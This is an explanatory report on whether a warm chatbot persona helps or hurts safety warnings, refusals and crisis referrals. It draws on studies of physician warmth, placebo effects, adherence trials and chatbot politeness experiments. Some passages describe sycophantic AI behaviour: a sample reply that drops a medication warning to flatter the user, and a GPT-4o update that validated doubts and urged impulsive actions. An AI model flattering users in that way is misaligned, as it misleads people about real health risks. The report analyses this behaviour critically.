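# Does a warm persona make AI safety warnings and refusals more or less effective?

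## What a warm persona is, and what it means for a warning to work

A chatbot has a warm persona when it consistently signals care and goodwill through a friendly tone, empathy, praise or reassurance. Many such chatbots also have to deliver unwelcome messages, such as a warning that a plan is dangerous, a refusal, the number of a crisis line, or a correction of something the user believes. Whether warmth makes people more likely to act on these messages has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a message working.

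Suppose a user writes that they have had enough of their antidepressant and will stop taking it tonight. A neutral reply might be: "Stopping this medicine suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety, and the depression can come back. Speak to your doctor or pharmacist before you skip a dose." A warm reply might add one sentence before these two: "I'm so sorry these weeks have been hard, and it makes sense that you want to be done with this." The added sentence signals goodwill without changing the medical content.

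### Warmth, competence and anthropomorphism

Social psychologists hold that people judge a stranger on two dimensions, warmth and competence. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) describes warmth as whether the other person means well, and competence as whether that person can act on those intentions. Warmth includes friendliness, kindness, empathy, honesty and trustworthiness, and competence includes knowledge, skill and efficiency. The best-known version of the idea is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to describe how people see social groups. Howe and colleagues apply the two dimensions to medicine, where a patient wants a doctor who "gets it" (the illness and its treatment) and who also "gets me."

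Honesty counts as part of warmth, so a user who reads the sympathetic opening has some reason, from ordinary social habit, to assume the next two sentences are written in good faith. This habit is sensible between people because kindness is some evidence of good intentions. But a chatbot's kindness can come from a menu setting, so it is poor evidence of whether the warning is right.

Competence means how able and knowledgeable a speaker seems, judged separately from warmth. A reply that explained in flat prose why the symptoms occur would seem more competent than the neutral one but no warmer. In practice, the two impressions influence each other. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017) showed 1,377 people photographs of a physician alongside a fixed script. When the physician made eye contact, had an open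 posture and looked concerned, people rated the physician about 1.5 points warmer on a five-point scale and about 0.4 points more competent, although the words were the same. So if a warm warning works better than a neutral one, part of the reason may be that it seems more competent, and researchers can't detect this if they measure only warmth.

Anthropomorphism is giving a machine human features such as a name, a face or feelings, or seeing such features in it. A chatbot can be humanlike without being warm. Placing a portrait and the name "Dr. Ellis" above the neutral reply makes the chatbot more humanlike but leaves its tone just as flat. It is harder to make a chatbot warm without making it humanlike, because "I'm so sorry" already implies someone who feels sorry. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied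 a chatbot's warmth and competence independently, at three levels each. People saw the warmer versions as more human, but competence had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Trust depended mainly on competence and only a little on warmth. That part of the experiment had 58 participants, most of them probably students, so the effect sizes are rough. The pattern is still a reason to be cautious about any study that adds a face, a name and a caring tone together and attributes the result to "warmth."

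Sycophancy, as distinct from warmth, is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic reply to the same user might sound as kind as the warm version but leave out the warning: "You know your own body best, so trust that feeling."

### How developers set warmth

Part of a chatbot's manner comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score reflects accuracy, safety, and whether users like the reply. If the signals favor friendly replies, the model becomes friendlier. There is evidence that training for warmth also changes the substance of a model's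 answers.

Developers also place a system prompt, a block of instructions that users do not normally see, before every conversation. Anthropic's published *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) includes the line "Claude uses a warm tone" and asks for kindness toward the user, but also for honesty and a willingness to push back. Under the prompt, the model may keep a conversational tone when it declines a request, but it must never use bullet points then, because "the additional care helps soften the blow."

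Users can also set warmth themselves. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Warmth menu with the options More, Default and Less. "More" makes the chatbot "sound more sincere and kind, with a friendly tone." "Less" tells it to "keep the same response length and completeness" in a more neutral tone, an instruction missing from the definition of "More." The page illustrates both with advice on a job interview. The warm sample opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The neutral one also covers researching the company and confirming the logistics. A two-sentence illustration on a help page is weak evidence, but it does show how easily encouragement can displace content.

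### Four kinds of message

A warning tells someone about a hazard so they can avoid it. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews two decades of experiments on labels, signs and alarms. It lists four parts of a good warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding them. Both versions of the medicine reply include every part except the signal word.

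A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, for safety reasons or because the system does not know. If the user asks for a day-by-day schedule for coming off the drug alone, the chatbot might decline and explain why. Partial compliance means giving general information but withholding the usable detail without saying so. For example, the chatbot might offer general remarks about reducing doses slowly but silently leave out every number. Anthropic's prompt can lead to partial compliance because it instructs the model, when a user shows signs of disordered eating, to give no specific numbers or targets for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. A reply that follows this instruction is partial compliance unless it explains the omission, which makes it a refusal of part of the request.

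A crisis referral is a recommendation that a person at risk contact a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. Many people do not follow it, so some researchers add a barrier reduction message, a short text with a question about why the person will not contact the helpline and a response to their particular reason.

A correction tells the user that a belief they hold is false and explains why. The user in the example might add that the dose is too low for stopping to matter. A correction has to change that belief, which the warning alone isn't meant to do.

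### From delivery to action

Wogalter and colleagues describe a model in which a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, hold attitudes and beliefs that fit it, feel motivated and finally act. Delivery can also fail with a chatbot because, unlike a printed label, it writes each reply anew and may leave the warning out. The medicine warning can fail at five points.

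| Step | How the warning fails there | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model delivers it | The reply sympathizes and never mentions the danger of stopping | The transcript |
| The user notices it | The user reads the kind opening and skims the rest | A surprise question afterward about what the reply contained |
| The user understands it | The user takes "speak to your doctor" for a courtesy | The user's own paraphrase |
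| The user accepts it | The user decides that the company is only protecting itself from lawsuits | Belief in the danger, before and after |
| The user acts on it | The user agrees, but the next appointment is three weeks away and the pills stop tonight | Pharmacy refills or a pill count |

The last row is uptake, which means acting on a message, as distinct from liking it. For a crisis referral, uptake is contacting the helpline. For a correction, it is giving up the belief and any plan based on it. For a refusal on safety grounds, it is dropping the plan rather than rewording the request or taking it to another chatbot.

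Uptake can also be partial. Wei and Ren (2026), in *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, distinguish between starting a protective behavior, doing it correctly and keeping it up. Their framework is theoretical and concerns epidemics, but the distinction also fits a user who takes tonight's pill, halves the dose a few days later and quits by the end of the month. A study that measured only whether the user took tonight's pill would count this as a success.

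Some failures have nothing to do with tone. In its prompt, Anthropic tells the model to recommend one eating-disorder helpline over another because the other has been permanently disconnected. A referral to the disconnected number could succeed at the first four steps and still fail at the fifth.

Warmth can matter as early as the second step, through layout. According to Wogalter and colleagues, people attend longer to warnings in lists than in paragraphs, and comply with them more. But Anthropic's prompt rules out formatting in friendly or emotional conversations, where it might feel too formal. Findings about product labels may not carry over to a three-sentence chat reply, but an unformatted warning in the sixth sentence of a long, sympathetic message has little to set it apart.

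### Why satisfaction is the wrong measure

A satisfaction rating measures how the user felt about an exchange, not whether any of the five steps happened. A user who never noticed the warning may rate the warm reply highly. Another may resent the neutral reply for spoiling the plan and give it a low rating, but keep taking the medicine.

Naveed and Fain (2026) measured this mismatch in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed one underlying model to adopt several personas, ranging from an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement to a strongly sycophantic one, and compared these with the model's default behavior. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then used the personas to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their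 emails. They rated the objective persona lowest for respect and satisfaction, but neither how often they changed their opinions nor the quality of their finished emails differed detectably between personas. The study does not settle what effect a warm warning has, because the personas varied more in agreement than in warmth and no participant was in danger.

Users rated the strongly sycophantic persona no higher than the default. This seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the model more. The different comparison groups probably explain the discrepancy. Naveed and Fain's default model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, which left little room for more flattery to raise ratings.

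OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Users who tried the update before release liked it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The updated model validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days.

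Longer questionnaires do not fix this. Howe and colleagues point out that standard patient surveys ask about both the provider's courtesy and the information the provider gave on medicines, so a single total mixes warmth with competence. Asking people whether they would comply is also a weaker measure than it seems, because Wogalter and colleagues note that these ratings rise and fall with ratings of how hazardous the product seems, as if both reflected one general impression of danger. They treat observed compliance in real settings as the ideal measure and stated intentions as a substitute when observation would be too expensive or put people at risk. Observing suicidal users or people stopping medicines often has these problems, which is why much of the evidence on chatbots consists of intentions and ratings.

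### What warmth might do

One argument for warmth is that it increases trust. If warmth suggests good intentions, users should be less inclined to suspect that the company is protecting itself. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which perceived warmth and competence were the strongest predictors of trust in AI, and in which warm, competent chatbots persuaded more people to donate to charity. In Wei and Ren's framework, low trust in the messenger can keep people from taking an action that is otherwise feasible.

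Warmth may also reduce psychological reactance, the urge to resist a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. A user told "Speak to your doctor before you skip a dose" may resist because the warning tells them what to do with their own body. They may resist less if the assistant first acknowledges that wanting to skip the dose makes sense.

However, a tired reader may take that same sentence, "It makes sense that you want to be done with this," for approval, because it is so close to "it makes sense to stop." Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011), in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, argue that politeness takes mental effort to decode and creates confusion about what a speaker means, which is dangerous when stakes are high, as in the choice of a treatment. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), a review of how people express likelihood, gives the example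 of doctors who call a tumor "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often see through the understatement, but those who take it literally underestimate the risk. It is unclear whether users make the same allowance for a chatbot. The problem here is softened wording, though, and the warm reply in the example keeps the warning at full strength. A developer could require that.

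A refusal can also cause an expectancy violation, the reaction people have when a speaker behaves better or worse than its manner led them to expect. After an hour of friendly help, a refusal to write the dose schedule may feel like a betrayal, whereas users would expect a refusal from a curt chatbot and might be pleasantly surprised if it was kind. Either reaction could change how much the user likes the chatbot without changing their decision about the pills.

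Overtrust is more trust than a system's accuracy warrants, and it shows when people follow wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the earlier findings on warm chatbots as mixed. In one experiment it cites, users put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser even though its guidance was objectively worse. Extroversion is not the same as warmth, but it is closely related, so the same worry applies. If warmth makes people more likely to believe whatever a chatbot says, it strengthens their belief in a correct warning against stopping the antidepressant and in a false assurance that stopping is harmless equally. If the chatbot in an experiment is always right, overtrust looks the same as warranted trust, so researchers have to let the chatbot be wrong some of the time and see who still follows it.

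## Warm doctors and trusted public messengers: do people follow their advice?

Doctors have long had to give unwelcome advice kindly, as chatbots now do, and researchers have run many experiments on how patients respond. Most of these experiments concern good news, such as a promise that a treatment will help. Warnings are harder to deliver because they predict harm and following them is usually inconvenient. One experiment with an inert skin cream bears on warnings more directly than most, because it included both a hopeful and an unwelcome prediction and varied the provider's warmth.

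### The skin-prick experiment

Howe, Goyer and Crum (2017), in *Harnessing the placebo effect*, studied how a health care provider's manner changes the effect of what she tells a patient. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to help, and a nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting it to hurt. The 164 healthy participants thought they had joined a study of food preferences and needed an allergy test first, according to Jarrett (2017) in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent*. A woman playing the provider pricked their skin with histamine, which raises a small, itchy bump called a wheal, and then applied a cream that was only moisturizer. She told some participants "This cream is going to stop the reaction" and others "This cream is going to enhance the reaction," as quoted by Bierman, Weil and Dahmer (2024) in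 *Placebo and the law of identification*.

The provider had trained to play four versions of the role: warm and competent, only warm, only competent, and neither (Howe et al., 2019). When she was warm, she introduced herself, used the participant's name, made eye contact and sat close by, in a room with posters of animals such as a red panda. When she was competent, she spoke without filler words, made no mistakes and wore a long white coat with a nametag that identified her as an MD. When she was not competent, she put the blood pressure cuff on upside down, and papers lay scattered around the room. An assistant measured the wheals from tracings without knowing which version each participant had met.

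Every version of the visit took the same time, unlike in some other studies. In one of those, 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome received sham acupuncture, with needles that never pierced the skin, and those with a friendly, confident practitioner reported more relief. But according to *A Qualitative Systematic Review of Effects of Provider Characteristics and Nonverbal Behavior*, the friendly sessions lasted 45 minutes and the reserved ones five, so those patients may have been responding to the extra attention as much as to the practitioner's manner.

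In the skin-prick experiment, the provider's manner changed how much her words about the cream affected the skin reaction. When she was warm and competent, wheals shrank more in participants who expected the cream to help than in those who expected it to hurt. When she was neither, the wheals kept growing at the same rate whatever she had said. When she was only warm or only competent, the effects fell in between. *Placebo effect may be harnessed to produce better care outcomes*, an American Medical Association article, reports that the largest wheals appeared in participants whose provider seemed competent but offered little warmth and no hopeful message. This is not good evidence that coldness does more damage than incompetence, because the warm-only and competent-only versions did not differ reliably.

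Warmth and competence could widen the gap between the hopeful group and the other group by strengthening the promise, the prediction of harm, or both. The evidence here suggests that they strengthened the promise. Bierman and colleagues report that participants who heard it from the warm, competent provider had a significantly smaller reaction than average (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The researchers had expected the same manner to strengthen the prediction of harm too, but Jarrett reports that they found no evidence of this.

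That null result is weak. The experiment divided 164 people among eight combinations of manner and message and a group that received no cream, an average of about eighteen per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants who heard the prediction of harm had somewhat larger reactions than those who received no cream, but the difference was not statistically significant, which left little effect for warmth to strengthen. The hopeful message also had no significant effect when all the provider's manners were combined. Skin reactions may also be a poor way to detect the effects of suggestion. *Effects of Open- and Closed-Label Nocebo and Placebo Suggestions on Itch* describes a separate histamine experiment with about 90 people in which neither hopeful nor negative suggestions changed the size of the wheal or of the redness around it, although skin temperature rose less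 after the hopeful ones.

The prediction of harm also differs from a real warning because it named a hazard and a consequence but gave participants no decision to make, so the experiment cannot measure whether people follow warnings. A stronger nocebo effect would also have been undesirable. Doctors have to mention side effects, and if warmth strengthened this effect, warm doctors would cause more of the nausea and headaches they warn about. Similarly, a user who reads that stopping an antidepressant can cause dizziness might feel dizzier if the chatbot is warm.

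The wider literature on hopeful messages has similar findings. *A Qualitative Systematic Review of Effects of Provider Characteristics and Nonverbal Behavior* covers 34 studies, and in all seven that examined nonverbal manner and placebo or nocebo effects, the friendlier manner had the better result. In one of the seven, a study of 293 women with menstrual pain, a cold and formal clinician cancelled out the benefit of positive expectations and left the women more anxious. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and nearly all of the seven dealt with treatments that were supposed to help. Still, they are good reason to think that warmth makes reassurance more effective. That isn't always good in a chatbot, because reassurance is sometimes the wrong message.

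### Whether patients take their medicine

Taking a medicine as a doctor advised, which researchers call adherence, is much closer to what a warning has to achieve. About half of patients with chronic conditions do not take their long-term treatment as prescribed, according to *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies with 8,671 patients, all from 2014 or later.

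Seventeen of these were cross-sectional, meaning they measured communication and adherence at one point in time and looked for a link. All seventeen found that patients of better communicators adhered better. Eight reported the link as a correlation, and the pooled value was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.44), which is moderate on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that value, patients' ratings of their practitioner's communication would account for about 12% of the differences in adherence.

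The randomized trials are less encouraging. Five of them tested whether better communication improved the taking of medicines.

| Trial | What practitioners added | How researchers measured adherence | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 80 cancer patients | Motivational interviewing by a nurse | Patients' own reports | 83.0 | 68.1 |
| France, 377 people with diabetes | Interviews with a pharmacist | Pharmacy refills | 94.8 | 92.3 |
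| United States, 186 patients | Phone calls from a pharmacist | Medical charts | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| United States, 30 pneumonia patients | Motivational interviewing by a pharmacist | Pharmacy checks and patients' own reports | 87% | 64% |
| United States, 16 heart failure patients | Discharge counseling by a pharmacist | Patients' own reports | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The trials used different scales, so Keshtkar and colleagues converted each difference into a standardized mean difference (SMD), the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. The pooled SMD was 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average patient who received the extra communication ahead of about 70% of the comparison group, which would be a useful improvement. But the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.05 to 1.11, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from no effect to a very large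 one.

I² estimates how much of the variation between trial results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. It was 90% here, so the five trials probably did not measure a single common effect, and their average describes none of them well. Keshtkar and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

Most of the disagreement comes from the Turkish trial, where the gap between groups was roughly 1.8 standard deviations. The other four trials, all involving pharmacists, give a pooled SMD of 0.13 (-0.08 to 0.33) with an I² of only 22%. The apparent sizable benefit therefore depends on 80 patients who reported their own pill-taking. Patients who have just had several supportive conversations with a nurse may take more of their medicine, or they may only say they do to avoid disappointing the nurse. In the two largest trials, which used refills and charts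 instead of patients' own reports, adherence was almost the same across groups. A sixth trial, with 44 cancer patients, tried to improve how hospital physicians communicated and found no significant difference in adherence to medical advice in general.

The correlations could be stronger than the trial results for several reasons. Causation may run the other way, since a doctor finds it easier to be warm toward a patient who follows advice, and a patient whose treatment is going well may give the doctor some of the credit. A third factor, such as longer appointments or years with the same practice, could improve both communication and adherence. In 18 of the 24 studies, patients reported their own adherence, so a generally contented patient could rate both the doctor and their own adherence highly. Random assignment deals with the first two problems because, on average, it makes the groups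 alike at the start, but patients can still exaggerate their adherence.

In *Correlational Linkages Between Doctor Empathy and Doctor-Rated Patient Adherence*, Mai and Li (2026) surveyed 459 doctors at primary-level clinics in Zhejiang Province, China. The more empathic doctors reported better adherence among their patients, but the association was weak, with a standardized coefficient of 0.17. It could also arise without any effect on patients, because the doctors answered the questions about both their own empathy and their patients' adherence, and a doctor who feels close to patients may assume that they take their pills.

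Still, the trials do not show that communication is useless. In France, the comparison group scored 92.3 without the interviews, which left little room for improvement. The comparison patients in these trials also received ordinary care, often from practitioners who were presumably polite. A 2009 meta-analysis, which Keshtkar and colleagues discuss, was more favorable. It covered only physicians, found significant effects in both intervention and observational studies, and estimated that patients whose physicians communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of non-adherence. Keshtkar and colleagues think the variety of practitioners and methods in the newer trials explains the difference, which is plausible but hard to check with so few trials.

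None of these trials isolated warmth. Motivational interviewing, for example, is a style of counseling that draws out the patient's own reasons for changing, so it combines empathy with questions, information and repeated contact. If the Turkish result is real, the questions may have caused it. An experiment on warmth has to change only the manner while keeping the medical content fixed, which is easier with a script.

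### The animated doctor

Dai and MacDorman (2018), in *The doctor's digital double*, used such a script. They asked 738 university students to play a patient in an online consultation with a "Dr. Richards." He tells the patient that a blood test suggests diabetes, explains that the disease can cause blindness and kidney disease, and asks the patient to come back for another test. Unlike the prediction about the cream, his message has the main parts of a warning, including an instruction. About 60% of his words were the same for everyone, and in the rest he was either caring and encouraging or rude.

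The researchers also varied how competent the doctor seemed by having a nurse announce at the end either that he had won a fellowship or that a patient was suing him for malpractice. They showed some participants a video of a human actor and others a computer-animated copy of him with the same recorded voice.

Afterward, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the doctor's advice, on a scale from -1 to 1. The kind doctor scored 0.45 higher than the rude one, a gap of about one standard deviation. The doctor with the fellowship scored only 0.07 higher than the one with the lawsuit. The animated doctor scored 0.08 higher than the human actor, and the benefit of a good manner did not differ detectably between them.

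The researchers' own checks give reason to doubt that warmth matters far more than competence. When they asked 222 of the participants to rate the doctor, the news of the fellowship or the lawsuit changed ratings of his competence by just 0.11, while his bedside manner changed them by 0.38. Participants apparently thought that a rude doctor was also a bad one. Part of the large effect of manner may therefore be an effect of competence, and the study had no strong test of competence to compare it with. Kadambi and colleagues, who varied a chatbot's warmth and competence more evenly, found that trust depended mainly on competence.

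The rude doctor is also a poor stand-in for a neutral one. He rolls his eyes, calls a colleague's workplace a "ghetto clinic," and jokes that the patient's body is turning into crème brûlée. He undermines the medical message by saying that it "doesn't really matter" which type of diabetes the patient has, and he makes the advice harder to follow by offering an appointment for the second test only if somebody else cancels. The experiment shows that contempt makes people less willing to follow a warning, but it doesn't show whether a caring doctor would do better than a businesslike one. Chatbot developers face the choice between caring and businesslike, since few would consider an insulting persona.

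The kind doctor also reassured the patient repeatedly, with lines such as "don't be too concerned." Participants still said they were more willing to follow his advice than the rude doctor's, though such reassurance might be expected to weaken the warning. But the participants were students who risked nothing. A person with real symptoms might take "don't be too concerned" as permission to skip the second test, and asking participants what they intend to do would not reveal this.

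Bedside manner had a large effect on participants' intention to follow the doctor's advice but only a small one on how much they enjoyed the consultation, which is useful for interpreting satisfaction ratings. Adding enjoyment to participants' ratings of the doctor's warmth and competence did not significantly improve predictions of that intention.

### Doctors, nurses and peers as public messengers

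Patients can question their doctor and often see the same one again, but people watching a health video can do neither. Public campaigns are therefore better evidence than clinic visits of what a messenger can achieve without a relationship. However, these campaigns have mostly tested expertise and shared identity, and rarely warmth.

HIV prevention offers the most evidence on who should deliver a message, because some programs used health professionals and others used community members. *Conceptualizing the influence of social agents of behavior change* (Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues, 2006) combined evaluations of more than 150 of these programs. Experts produced more behavior change than lay community members did. People also changed more when the messenger resembled them in background and behavior, and the choice of messenger mattered especially for groups with little social power.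 The comparison is between different programs, so the ones with expert staff may have been better in other ways too. The finding about resemblance is also not direct evidence about warmth, even if people tend to assume good intentions in someone like themselves.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Breza and colleagues ran a large randomized trial of short Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas (*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, 2021). Randomly chosen US counties received many more of these advertisements than others. In the three days before each holiday, people in the heavily targeted counties cut the distance they traveled by about one percentage point more than people elsewhere. Recorded infections after the holidays were about 3.5% lower in the zip codes that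 received the campaign. The share of people who left home on the holiday did not change detectably.

The effects are small, but they were measured with phone location data and infection records rather than questionnaires, and the campaign reached millions of people. The trial is the best evidence here that advice from medical professionals can change the behavior of people they have never met. It does not show why, because the comparison areas mostly saw no such videos. The effect could come from the speakers' expertise, their warmth, or a timely reminder that anyone could have given.

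Torres and colleagues came closer to testing whether the messenger matters in *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (2021). They showed videos by physicians to more than 18,000 Black and White adults in the United States who had not finished college. They varied the physician's race and whether the video acknowledged that the disease had hit Black people harder. A control group watched videos on other health topics. Participants who saw the COVID-19 videos had about a tenth fewer gaps in their knowledge. They also reported slightly safer behavior, but that difference could have been chance. Neither sharing the physician's race nor hearing the acknowledgment made a detectable difference.

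A later placebo-cream experiment by Howe and other researchers raises doubt about whether ratings of warmth predict patients' physical responses. This time the provider's race and gender varied, and the patients were White. Patients rated female providers as warmer and more competent than male ones, yet their skin reacted more strongly after the cream when a woman had treated them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Subconscious race, gender bias toward providers may impact the body's response*. Reactions were also stronger with Black providers than with White or Asian ones, although patients had rated the Black providers warmer than the White ones. Shared race cannot be the whole explanation, because Asian men had results as good as White men's, Howe explains in Vice's *white people who got placebo from white doctors felt better study says*.

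The difference between Black and White providers was already present right after the skin prick, before anyone had applied the cream, so it was not only a response to the reassurance. The experiment also again measured a skin reaction rather than a decision. Still, it shows that people can sincerely rate someone as warmer and respond less well to that person's care, so higher warmth ratings in a chatbot study don't by themselves show that the chatbot has more influence.

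### What carries over to a chatbot

Wording is the easiest part of a doctor's warmth for a chatbot to copy. A chatbot can acknowledge a worry, use the person's name and ask what makes the advice hard to follow without changing the medical content. The animated doctor suggests that people respond to these signals even when the doctor is artificial. But a human actor voiced him, human writers wrote his lines, and participants knew him as a physician. The provider in the skin-prick experiment also relied on eye contact, closeness and a pleasant room, which a text chatbot lacks, and the experiment did not test her friendly words separately.

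A doctor's influence also depends on institutions. The "MD" nametag was informative because, outside an experiment, it usually means that the wearer has trained for years and passed examinations. A medical board can take away a doctor's license, and a patient can sue. These arrangements give patients a reason to believe an unwelcome warning even from a doctor they dislike, and they limit the damage a charming but incompetent doctor can do. A general-purpose chatbot has no medical license to lose. The company behind it may face lawsuits or regulators, but a user deciding whether to skip tonight's pill can't easily tell how reliable that makes any one reply. If a developer adds a white coat or the title "Dr.," the user sees the signal without the training and oversight it normally indicates.

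A continuing relationship is also hard for a chatbot to copy. The nurses and pharmacists in the adherence trials could call a patient again, and some could check whether the patient had collected the medicine. Dr. Richards asks his patient to return for another test. A doctor who warns someone about stopping an antidepressant can book an appointment for the following week, notice if the patient doesn't come, and prescribe a slower reduction in the dose. A chatbot may remember the conversation and ask about it later, but without access to medical records it usually has to rely on what the user says happened. It also can't write the new prescription, so its warning has to get the user to contact someone who can.

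## Chatbots that advise against a choice: polite and commanding wording

A chatbot lacks a doctor's credentials and follow-up appointments, so it has to rely mostly on wording to back up its advice. A command such as "Do not stop tonight" is hard to misread, but it can provoke psychological reactance, the urge to resist. Researchers have compared commands with gentler objections, first using robots and more recently using language models.

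### A blunt, a polite and a hesitating chatbot

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to imagine a plan that went against good advice and to tell a chatbot about it. Each person did this twice, once with a plan that mainly affected themselves (about food, sleep or money) and once with a plan that affected society (about travel, water use or voting). In the food scenario, for example, they had high blood pressure, had decided to eat better, and now wanted fast food for dinner. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then wrote an objection of one or two sentences. Each participant met only one of three styles:

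- Direct: "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke."
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal ...?"
- Hesitating: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

The hesitating chatbot imitated a person who accidentally reveals their real opinion and then corrects themselves. Like the polite chatbot, it usually suggested an alternative afterwards.

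After each chat, participants rated the message on scales from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it had affected their plan. A researcher who did not know which style each person had received sorted these descriptions into three groups.

| | Direct | Polite | Hesitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
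| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change the plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Would think about it but not change | 37.3% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Unaffected | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |

Polite wording caused the least anger and sense of threat, and about three times as many people said they would change their plan after polite wording as after direct wording. The statistical test for intention to change plans treated the 316 descriptions as independent, although each person gave two, so it overstates the certainty. But even if everyone's second answer had just repeated the first, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.035).

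The direct chatbot annoyed people, but anger was low in every group. Some people still wanted to do the opposite of what it advised. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." Researchers would miss this resistance if they measured only whether people believed the advice.

However, reactance does not explain all of the differences in intention. The hesitating chatbot made people feel as angry and threatened as the direct one did, yet they found it more persuasive, and about twice as many said they would change their plan. Some compared it to a sarcastic friend and liked that it challenged them. Others felt shamed, and one said they would probably be too upset to eat, which would be a serious failure for a chatbot whose users may have eating disorders.

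Many people found the polite chatbot dull. Cox and colleagues did not measure boredom directly, so they relied on the low surprise ratings and on written comments, in which participants called the chatbot "bland" and "generic." One expected to forget the message, and a few wanted it to be firmer. But in the single exchange tested, the three styles did not differ detectably in how far they grabbed people's attention or made them stop and think. Dullness could matter more for a diet coach that objects every evening than for a warning that a user sees once.

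The researchers told the model that the direct version did not need to include reasons, but they gave no such instruction for the other two. One polite message recommended vegetables and grains because they might be healthier, while the direct messages only said what not to do and what to do instead. Some of the polite version's advantage may therefore come from its explanations rather than its tone. Cox and colleagues point out that participants complained about the direct chatbot's style rather than its content, although several also wanted fuller answers. The direct chatbot is also blunter than the neutral reply about the antidepressant, which gives reasons.

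The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants didn't have to give up a real dinner. The person they imagined had already decided to follow the healthy advice, so the chatbot was reminding them of their own resolution. Someone who has decided to stop an antidepressant may not have resolved to keep taking it, so a polite question might have less effect.

Politeness could also weaken a warning by making the problem seem less serious. "Have you considered a lighter meal?" mentions no hazard or consequence, so a reader may take it as a matter of taste. This hardly matters for one dinner, but "Have you considered speaking to your doctor?" might leave a user who plans to stop taking a medicine tonight unaware that doing so is risky. Cox and colleagues did not check how serious participants thought the problem was.

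A warning can respect the user's choice without being vague. In an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual that Cox and colleagues cite, people made a direct request and then added that the other person was free to decline. This felt less threatening than either a plain direct request or a polite one, and more people complied. In the antidepressant example, the chatbot would state the danger in full, tell the user to speak to a doctor first, and then add "This is your decision." Granting a small request is different from giving up a risky plan, so this wording would need to be tested on warnings.

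### Respect for choice, friendliness and agreement

People often use "warmth" for three things that a reply can do separately. It can respect the user's choice ("This is your decision"), be friendly ("I'm so sorry these weeks have been hard"), or agree with the user ("You're right, you don't need it anymore"). An overbearing relative, for example, may be friendly but leave no choice. Of the three, only agreement necessarily changes the content of a warning.

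The polite chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment mainly showed respect for choice. Some of its messages were also friendly, such as one that called a healthy meal "delightful," but it never agreed with the plan. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for respectful wording than for sympathy or praise.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise, one kind of friendliness, from agreement. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half used a version that gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and half used a neutral, professional one. Within each half, the chatbot either shifted toward the user's opinion or kept presenting both advantages and drawbacks. They measured reactance by feelings such as irritation and by negative thoughts such as looking for flaws in the replies.

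Agreement reduced reactance, which averaged 2.09 among people whose chatbot moved toward their view and 2.75 among those whose chatbot stayed balanced (p = 0.004). Praise had no significant effect on reactance (p = 0.115).

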